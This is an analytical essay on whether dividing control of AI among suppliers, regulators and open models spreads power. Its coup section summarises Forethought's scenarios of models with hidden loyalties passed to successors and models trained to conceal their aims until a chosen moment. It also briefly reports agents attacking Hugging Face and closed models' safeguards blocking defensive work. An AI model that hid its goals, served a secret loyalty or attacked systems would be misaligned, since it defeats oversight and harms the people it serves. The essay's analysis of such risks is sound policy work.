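Although control of chips is concentrated, no developer has held the lead in models for long. Epoch combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and that the lead then changed hands 17 times up to June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

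Those were changes in the leading model, and some left the same company in front. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7, passing Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.4, so the lead moved from Google to OpenAI. But when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, it passed OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Pro, which had scored 157.9. Many of the leads were also too small to mean much. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0 in June, with a plausible range of 158 to 169, while the range for GPT-5.5 Pro was 158 to 170.

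A near tie is better for customers than a frequent change of leader, because it means the second-best supplier is almost as good as the best. The top two models were still nearly tied in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164.

Spending has moved between companies too. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent and Google's from 7 to 21. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and so has an interest in this result, but if the estimates are even roughly right, a leading supplier can lose its position within two years. By the same figures, though, customers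 were moving within a very small group of suppliers. Three companies took 88 per cent of the spending in 2025, and their shares alone contribute about 2,770 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

The group is also entirely American. Epoch AI calculates that US companies have developed every model at the frontier of the index since 2023, and that the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. It also reports that openly released models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A delay of that length matters little to someone summarising documents, but it may be too long for someone defending a power grid against an attacker with the newest model.

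### Applications and personal agents

Applications are harder to count, because a legal research tool and a companion chatbot do not compete in the same market. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), a study for the Decentralization Research Center, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen instead looked for alternatives at each layer of the industry. They drew on 36 interviews, nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, and three case studies by the organisations that built the systems. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier model training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist at every other layer. They also concluded that these alternatives can be useful without matching the frontier.

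This is good evidence that other ways of building AI are possible, but much weaker evidence about how control is divided now, since a system can work well and have few users. The people who build alternatives are also unlikely to judge them as critically as others would. And an alternative application usually needs chips that someone else made, so the concentration that Vance-Law and Bligen found at the bottom of the industry affects the layers above it.

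Personal agents, which shop, send emails and make bookings for their users, could make the market for AI applications more concentrated. Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes this case in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (November 2026). He argues that language models are easy to swap, so developers are looking for another way to keep their customers. An agent that knows a person's preferences and has access to her bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot.

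As an agent becomes more useful, it also becomes more expensive to replace. Suppose the hospital network in the earlier example could replace its agent today for $600,000, and each year of use adds another $600,000 in permissions, routines and connections that staff would have to rebuild. After four years, leaving would cost $3 million. If the managers still plan three years ahead, the largest burden the supplier could impose without losing their business would rise from $200,000 to $1 million a year, even though the number of rival suppliers had not changed.

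Von Thun adds that the largest companies can spread their agents through products people already use. Google combines Gemini with Search and Android, Meta puts its Muse agent into WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft builds Copilot into Office. He also accuses the largest companies of restricting rivals' access to these platforms and buying up challengers.

Von Thun admits that the market for agents is still competitive, so his argument is a forecast. One weakness is that the information an agent holds about its user is mostly text, which the user could take to a rival if the supplier allowed it to be exported. A capable new agent might even do much of the transfer. Access to other companies' services is a bigger obstacle to switching, because a new agent cannot read a person's WhatsApp messages unless Meta allows it. Von Thun's proposal to require companies to make their services work with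 rival agents would address this directly, and would be easier to introduce before one or two agents become dominant.

### Investors in their own rivals

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return they received equity, a share of revenue, and some consultation and control rights, which varied by deal. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services.

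The staff thought such deals could make it harder for a developer to change cloud providers and could leave competing developers short of chips and engineers. They also pointed out that the cloud companies received confidential technical and business information about developers whose models compete with their own. The staff did not say whether any of the deals broke the law.

Three of the companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic with chips or computing power now have money in both. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and a few weeks later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion at the same time. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, as did Amazon, which already had money in Anthropic.

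Shared investors can weaken a customer's threat to leave. Court documents showed in early 2025 that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic. Suppose a customer who brings Google $10 million a year in profit moves to Anthropic and is equally profitable there. Google's stake would give it a claim to $1.4 million of that yearly profit, and it might also earn rent on the chips Anthropic used to serve the customer. Google would still prefer to keep the customer, but it would have less reason to try than if she were leaving for an unrelated company.

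A stake of this kind does not give the investor control. Google had no votes and no seat on Anthropic's board, and Britain's competition authority concluded in November 2024 that the partnership did not give Google material influence over Anthropic's policy. In March 2025 the authority decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The companies also still quarrel and compete. OpenAI has taken much of its business to Microsoft's rivals, which a subsidiary would be unlikely to do.

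A cloud company can have a lot of practical power over a developer even without voting rights in it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other developers' models to their own cloud customers, and the developer may have no say in how the cloud company uses the chips that run them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 per cent of the revenue from such sales as its own. A hospital that buys a model this way depends on both companies but may have a contract with only one.

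Developers also rent from direct competitors. In May 2026 Epoch reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX, xAI's owner, needs a return on its data centres and Anthropic needs chips, so each has a reason to treat the other well. But SpaceX could gain from a dispute if Anthropic's customers moved to SpaceX's own models. The risk to Anthropic depends on how much notice it would get before losing the capacity and how quickly Amazon or Google could replace it.

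### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Open models are supposed to free users from these dependencies. Most people get them from Hugging Face, which coordinated the BLOOM project and runs the main website where developers publish weights and datasets. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported.

Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep that promise. Whoever downloads a model needs chips to run it, so Nvidia profits from open models no matter who makes them. People who have a model's weights can also keep them and publish them elsewhere. Alibaba's ModelScope, a similar site in China, hosts many of the same models.

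The purchase is still a setback for pluralists, because Nvidia could use the site for its own ends without closing it. It could make Hugging Face's widely used software run best on Nvidia chips, display its own models more prominently, or learn from download figures which rival chips were becoming popular. Each would make it a little harder for another chip designer to gain customers. The index would not reflect any of this, because the sale need not immediately change any market share. For users of open models, the most important fact about the promise is that Nvidia can presumably withdraw it.

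### Models that make the same mistakes

Separately owned systems are of limited use as backups for one another if they fail on the same cases. Suppose the hospital network has three triage systems, each of which fails on 5 per cent of cases. If the failures are independent, all three systems fail on about one case in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they always fail on the same cases, all three fail on one case in 20.

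A rare shared cause can account for most simultaneous failures. Suppose that 1 per cent of the time something stops all three systems at once, such as a power cut, and that their other failures are independent. Each still fails 5 per cent of the time overall. The chance that all three fail together is then just over 1 per cent, about 80 times as high as if they were fully independent, even though four-fifths of each system's failures are independent. The network would do better to find out what the three systems have in common before buying a fourth.

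Separate actors can depend on the same way of making decisions, as well as on the same building. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two firms hiring from the same list of candidates. Each firm can use its own imperfect judgement or an algorithm available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms may choose the algorithm because it is more accurate, yet together hire worse people than if neither had used it.

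A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two hospitals are each hiring one surgeon, and one candidate is outstanding. Each hospital's own panel recognises her 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time. A hospital won't hire her if the method it uses fails to recognise her. If both hospitals use their own panels, and the panels err independently, both miss her in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, of cases. If both use the algorithm, they both miss her whenever it does, which is in 20 per cent of cases.

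Neither hospital has a reason to go back to its panel. When both use the algorithm, each hires the outstanding surgeon 40 per cent of the time. If one returned to its panel alone, it would hire her 60 per cent of the time when it chose first and 12 per cent when it chose second, or 36 per cent on average. She is nevertheless more likely to be out of work when both use the algorithm than when both use their panels. But if the algorithm recognised her 90 per cent of the time, sharing it would be better for everyone, so monoculture can be worth having when the common system is good enough.

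Hospitals that buy from different suppliers avoid this problem only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 language models' answers to standard test questions and a task in which models screened job applications. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce about 33 per cent, because each question had three wrong answers. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, tended to make more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

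Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time will agree on most questions because they are both accurate, so the researchers designed a measure of similarity that excludes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models still made more similar mistakes. When language models graded other models' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves. A hospital that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore get a more generous verdict than it should.

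These studies may exaggerate the problem. Some test questions are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, so good models will be marked wrong together for giving the better answer. The hospital most needs to know how often both models are wrong, but the 60 per cent figure measures only how often models agree when both are wrong.

Models resemble one another in open-ended writing too. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and compared what different models wrote. On a scale where 1 means practically the same text, the average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from about 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers described time as a river or a weaver. The same tendency would matter more in advice about a career or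 an election, because a person who consulted three companies' models might think she had heard three independent opinions.

Newer models have since replaced those used in all three studies, and a buyer needs to know about the particular systems on offer anyway. The hospital network could test these fairly cheaply by running two triage agents on 10,000 old cases for which doctors know the right answer. If each agent is wrong on 500 cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 25. Some overlap above that is likely, because certain patients are hard for anyone to assess. If both were wrong on 300, though, the second agent would protect the network against the first supplier's bankruptcy but do little to catch the first agent's mistakes.

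## Does dividing control make capture and seizure of power harder?

Pluralists argue that many independent bodies are harder to take over than one. They are right when every body has to agree before something harmful can happen, but adding more bodies makes capture easier when agreement from any one of them is enough. The bodies also have to be independent in practice. A second regulator adds little if the same company can capture both, and a second triage agent adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

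### Vetoes and permissions

Suppose a developer wants approval for an unsafe medical model. It has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each of five regulators, and its success with one does not affect its chances with the others. Regulators that stay honest will refuse. If a single regulator decided, the developer would have a 10 per cent chance of approval. If all five must approve, it has to capture every one, and its chance falls to 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If three of the five must approve, its chance is slightly under 1 per cent. If approval from any one is enough, the developer fails only when all five stay honest, which happens in 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of cases, so its chance rises to 41 per cent.

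These results reverse when the developer wants to stop something. If all five bodies must approve a new safety rule, a developer can block it by capturing any one of them, which it manages in 41 per cent of cases. Letting each body grant permission on its own protects people whom someone powerful wants to exclude unfairly. If any of five bodies can license a hospital, a ruler who wants to punish the hospital for criticising him has to capture all five.

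A rare shared cause can undo the benefit of having several bodies, just as one power cut could stop all the triage systems. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that one official gains the power to appoint all five regulators, the chance of capture is at least 1 per cent, even when all five must consent.

A customer with a harmful purpose needs only one willing AI supplier, so one supplier's refusal won't stop them. If each of eight suppliers is 90 per cent likely to refuse, and they decide independently, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one will agree to sell.

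### Separate regulators and small constituencies

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed chance of capturing each regulator, but dividing a regulator's work can also change how tempting a bribe is. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) modelled regulators who pursue their own interests and may hide what they learn about a company in return for a favour. A government can keep them honest by offering a reward for reporting that is worth at least as much as the favour. Laffont and Martimort showed that splitting tasks and information among several regulators can make these secret deals easier to prevent.

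Suppose a supplier to the hospital network has two faults to hide, one in its safety tests and one in how it stores patient records. Hiding only one is worth $1 million to the supplier, because the other will still cause a scandal. Hiding both is worth $10 million. An inspector who knows about both faults can ask for almost $10 million to keep quiet.

Now suppose a different inspector examines each fault, and neither knows what the other will report. One inspector's silence is worth $9 million to the supplier if the other also keeps quiet, but only $1 million if the other reports. An inspector who wants to be sure the supplier will accept can therefore ask for no more than $1 million. The government can keep both honest with rewards totaling about $2 million instead of $10 million.

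The result depends on Laffont and Martimort's assumption that regulators make only offers the company will accept whatever its circumstances. A bolder inspector might ask for $9 million and risk a refusal, and two inspectors who shared information could together ask for the full $10 million. The model therefore supports separating regulators only if they do not work together.

The political scientist Grant McConnell drew a nearly opposite conclusion from the history of American agencies in *Private Power and American Democracy* (1966). He argued that a small, specialised constituency is more likely to have one dominant interest, and that the few people who oppose it have no allies. An agency that answers only to such a constituency tends to become its instrument. One of his cases was federal grazing land in the American West. Ranchers with grazing permits elected local boards to advise the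 government, and in practice these boards largely decided who could use the land. When Congress cut the grazing agency's budget in the 1940s, some boards helped pay its staff. McConnell preferred broad national constituencies, for much the same reason that Madison preferred a large republic.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of division. In Laffont and Martimort's model, knowledge of one company is divided among several regulators. The agencies McConnell studied divided the public, so each dealt with one organised group while hardly anyone else paid attention. If one regulator checked an AI supplier's safety tests and another checked its handling of data, they would resemble the regulators in the model. A special board for triage software might resemble the grazing boards, since it would meet the same few suppliers every month and seldom hear from a patient.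 The Cosmos Institute's proposal that each profession should govern AI in its own field carries a similar risk.

### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Capture usually leaves an institution in place and changes whom it serves, whereas a coup replaces the government. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to stage a coup in an established democracy. They assume that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, cyberattacks and political strategy. Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators are restrained by their need for soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey.

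A leader could remove that restraint by replacing them with AI systems loyal only to him. Forethought imagines a military crisis in which a country rushes to deploy robot soldiers. Their makers have trained them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Having more developers would help little unless they all refused to build such machines, because the government is the buyer and can demand the same chain of command from each. Wider access would not help much, since a citizen with an excellent AI model still could not make a robot soldier disobey.

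Forethought's proposals for dividing command are more promising. One option is to let each officer control only a small group of robots. Another is to require several officials to approve a large operation and allow a court to forbid it. Both options divide the power to block an operation, and they could work even if one honest company built every robot.

An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely person to arrange this. He could order obedient AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to their successors. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until a chosen moment, though in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover. Having more developers would help, because a rival with similar skills could audit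 a suspect model or use its own systems to monitor it. Wider public access would help less, because finding a well-hidden loyalty may require the training data, code and development records, which ordinary users do not see.

Buying military AI from several suppliers could reduce or increase the danger of hidden loyalties. If each of five suppliers independently has a 10 per cent chance of supplying AI with a hidden loyalty, the chance that all of them do is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single supplier. Forethought therefore wants production balanced so that no supplier's machines could carry out a coup alone. This may be hard, since Forethought also notes that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening. The suppliers must also avoid using the same developer's AI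 to design their machines, or that developer could compromise them all.

The third danger is that a few people could have much better AI than everyone else. Having several developers with similar abilities would make this less likely, but a small group inside one company could still keep its best models to itself. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become a very large advantage. Executives could also replace their researchers with AI, leaving few employees who know what the company's best models can do.

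Wider access addresses exclusive control more directly, but it may also give criminals dangerous tools. Forethought therefore recommends different rules for different abilities. Under its proposal, developers would usually share strategic advice widely and give cyber tools first to people who protect critical systems. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that does AI research, and several public bodies would oversee military AI. Buying from several suppliers would make a government less dependent on one company, but it would not stop a president or general from keeping the best system for himself.

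In Forethought's scenarios, having more developers helps much more against hidden loyalties than against a chain of command that ends with one person. The number of developers is therefore a poor measure of protection against an AI-enabled coup, though the scenarios cannot show how likely such a coup is.

### One Western project or several?

Some proposals would merge the leading American and allied efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. It identifies three main effects on the concentration of power.

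A merger would remove the rivals best able to recognise misconduct and most interested in exposing it. For example, researchers at Amazon, which sells its own models, found the way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The merged project would also have less incentive to sell advanced AI to everyone else, because it would no longer have to compete for customers. A merger would also bring the developer closer to the US government. Because there is only one president, a single project could get more official attention and government resources than each of several projects could.

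Forethought accepts that careful design could limit the power of a single project. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and rules could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But such rules would be less robust than competition, because a project could abandon them without losing customers to a rival. Forethought also asks what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it became very powerful.

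Forethought's best guess, in what it describes as a rough research note, is that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought is very uncertain about this, and also says that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. Power might become highly concentrated even with several projects, in which case merging them would make less difference. The mechanisms described in the note are plausible, but it does not measure their size. The note therefore gives more reason to doubt that one project would be safe than to favour any particular number of projects.

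### The developers' own argument

AI developers have used a version of the pluralist argument since OpenAI's founding in December 2015. Its co-founder Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have superior power. Sam Altman, another co-founder, expected many AI systems to restrain the occasional bad actor, much as most people together restrain criminals.

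This assumes that defenders can use AI about as effectively as attackers. That is a fair assumption for email fraud but a weak one for engineered viruses, because making a vaccine for everyone takes much longer than releasing a virus.

OpenAI's founders soon qualified the argument. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. In 2017 he warned Musk against a company structure that could give Musk absolute control over AGI, pointing out that they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an AI dictatorship. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Keeping that promise might make development safer, but would leave one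 fewer independent developer.

Altman later wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. The first two goals require only that many people can use AI. Avoiding too much concentration in any one company or country is more demanding, because it would limit OpenAI's own power too.

Developers have also kept their most dangerous tools from the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Claude Mythos model to defend computer systems. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. In September OpenAI announced that only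 a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

Restricting access to Mythos is close to Forethought's advice to give cyber tools to defenders first, and it is probably safer than an immediate public release. But the company chooses the defenders, and they may also be attackers. The court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, had begun using Mythos. Restricted access therefore creates, at least for a while, the kind of exclusive group that OpenAI's founders warned about. The danger depends partly on whether outsiders can see what the group's members do with the tools.

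### The dispute over Claude's military uses

Forethought recommended that AI companies write limits on government use into their contracts, partly because a government cannot change such terms by itself. But in 2026 the US Department of Defense got around Anthropic's limits by turning to other suppliers.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the defence department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or directly see how the department used its models.

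In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the people who wrote existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second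 implied that it was essential to national security.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

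About a dozen agencies then cut off or suspended Claude, most within a week. They included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress designed to be partly independent of the president. The agencies bought and used AI separately, but a single instruction changed what they all did.

Two courts reached different results, partly because Hegseth had acted under two statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled mainly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a statute about sabotage by adversaries. It also accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

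On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable finding of risk, while the dissenting judge thought the statute required malice. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility.

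The courts also assessed the technical danger differently. The California court emphasised that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory supply updates. The law firm observed that "the government only had to win once". Having two statutes to use was like having two bodies that could each grant permission. If each designation had independently had a 50 per cent chance of surviving in court, there would have been a 75 per cent chance that at least one survived.

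On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

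### Did rival suppliers restrain the state?

Rival suppliers helped the government get around Anthropic's refusal more than they restrained the government. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Anthropic's refusal would have worked as a veto only if all of these companies had refused too.

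OpenAI may still have obtained some limits of its own. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety software in place, and involves staff with security clearances. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI has more practical ways to notice or block misuse than Anthropic had.

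The contract itself is less reassuring. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department can change its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. However, the published passage dates only one directive, on testing, and does not clearly tie the promise of human control to the policy in force at signing.

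On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. These additions followed public criticism, which may have helped produce them.

Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best". The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the limits would hold. Outsiders cannot inspect classified use, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI's technical controls make up for the flexible wording. No published evidence shows that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance, and OpenAI says the Pentagon considers it illegal, so the dispute may have been mainly about who had the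 final say.

Defenders of the department argue that elected leaders should have that say. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that people accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or restrict vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A hospital might have the same concern about dependence. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a military that relied on one company could become subject to that company's changing views.

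Choosing another supplier is a reasonable answer to that risk. But unlike a hospital, the department has power over people who are not its suppliers or customers. The ban on mass surveillance in Anthropic's contract protected Americans who had no part in the deal, and the department's freedom to switch suppliers weakened that protection. A law against such surveillance would bind the department whichever company it bought from, and elected legislators would have made it. The contract was a poor substitute for such a law, but better than nothing if Congress did not act.

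Competition did not make the government wholly independent of Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior defence official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Officials apparently still wanted something from Anthropic that they could not get as easily elsewhere.

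Having many customers also protected Anthropic. Harris and Cho report that the dispute made some contractors cautious but public use of Claude surged. A company that sold only to the military could hardly have survived refusing the military's terms. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors threatened this protection because it could have cost Anthropic private customers too. The California court ruled that he had no legal authority to impose the ban.

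OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked it to offer every developer the same terms. But OpenAI went ahead with its own agreement without waiting for the government to drop its threats against Anthropic. Rivals could resist such pressure together, but each would have to give up a contract that another might take.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make suppliers less likely to resist. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials asked the court in October to reconsider. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. If they are right, the remaining suppliers no longer decide independently whether to refuse, because each knows what happened to Anthropic.

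## Do open models and public computing give outsiders real power?

Outsiders who cannot influence a supplier or a government may still be able to get AI resources of their own. They can download a model, apply for time on a public supercomputer, or train a model with others over the internet. But they still need chips, and they usually depend on someone else to make the next model.

### What an outsider can do with open weights

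Developers who release a model's weights usually keep the training data, code and methods to themselves, as *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains. A hospital that downloads the weights can test the model and keep using the same version for as long as it likes. But it cannot find out which medical texts the model learned from or rebuild the model without the bad ones.

Having a model's weights is most useful when a supplier would refuse to help. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) describes such a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff first tried to use closed frontier models for the defence, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff then used GLM, an open Chinese model, without needing anyone's permission.

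The largest open models are expensive to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a common form of compression, its weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 18 chips. In practice a buyer would use three servers with eight chips each, which leaves some memory for users' requests. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, 24 chips cost about $630,000 a year, and a backup set doubles that. The imaginary hospital network, which pays its supplier $4 million a year, could afford this if it could also find the engineers, but a village clinic could not. Smaller models are much cheaper. One with 30 billion parameters needs only 15 gigabytes at four bits, which fits on a good graphics card. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in August 2025 models small enough for consumer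 hardware matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

Adapting a model costs far less than training one. A popular method, LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, a table of weights in the model might have 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million numbers. LoRA could add the product of two thin tables, one 8,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,000. These contain 256,000 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many, and only they change during training. A hospital adapting a model this way still needs enough memory to hold the whole model.

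Many organisations avoid the trouble by renting an open model from a hosting company. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to many different models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models' share of the text processed on this gateway rose from 11 per cent in April 2026 to 29 per cent in June. Customers who rent open models depend on a host, but less than they would depend on a closed developer. Several hosts can offer the same weights, so a customer who falls out with one can use the same model through another, without testing a replacement from scratch. No host can retire the model for everyone, as OpenAI could with GPT-5.

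### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

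Those gaps are measured on the day of release and widen until a better open model arrives. Kimi's gap had reached 93 days by 3 December. If a new open leader appeared every 60 days, always 64 days behind at release, a user who switched to each one would be between 64 and 124 days behind, or 94 on average. The four-month average gap that Epoch AI found for early 2026 equals 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

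The gap between open and closed models is wider in some fields than in others. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model for cyber tasks, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, closer than the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open models. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In finance, however, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on one research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

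These figures may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that private testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosts that may run them badly, which could make the gap look larger than it is. Raschka notes that all such comparisons leave out closed models that developers have not released.

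RedMonk argues that most buyers should ask whether a model is good enough rather than whether it is the best. That is right for the triage agent, because an open model that ranks patients safely today will still do so after a closed model overtakes it. The argument is less reassuring for defenders whose attackers have a newer model.

### Who can withdraw open models?

Nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have copied them, but a developer can stop releasing new ones. RedMonk found that Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days with a later version, and never released those of its largest model, Behemoth. American developers that release weights now often take a hundred days or more, while Chinese developers usually take 10 to 14. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. A hospital that relied on open releases might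 manage with an old model for a while, but it would have no say in whether the releases continued.

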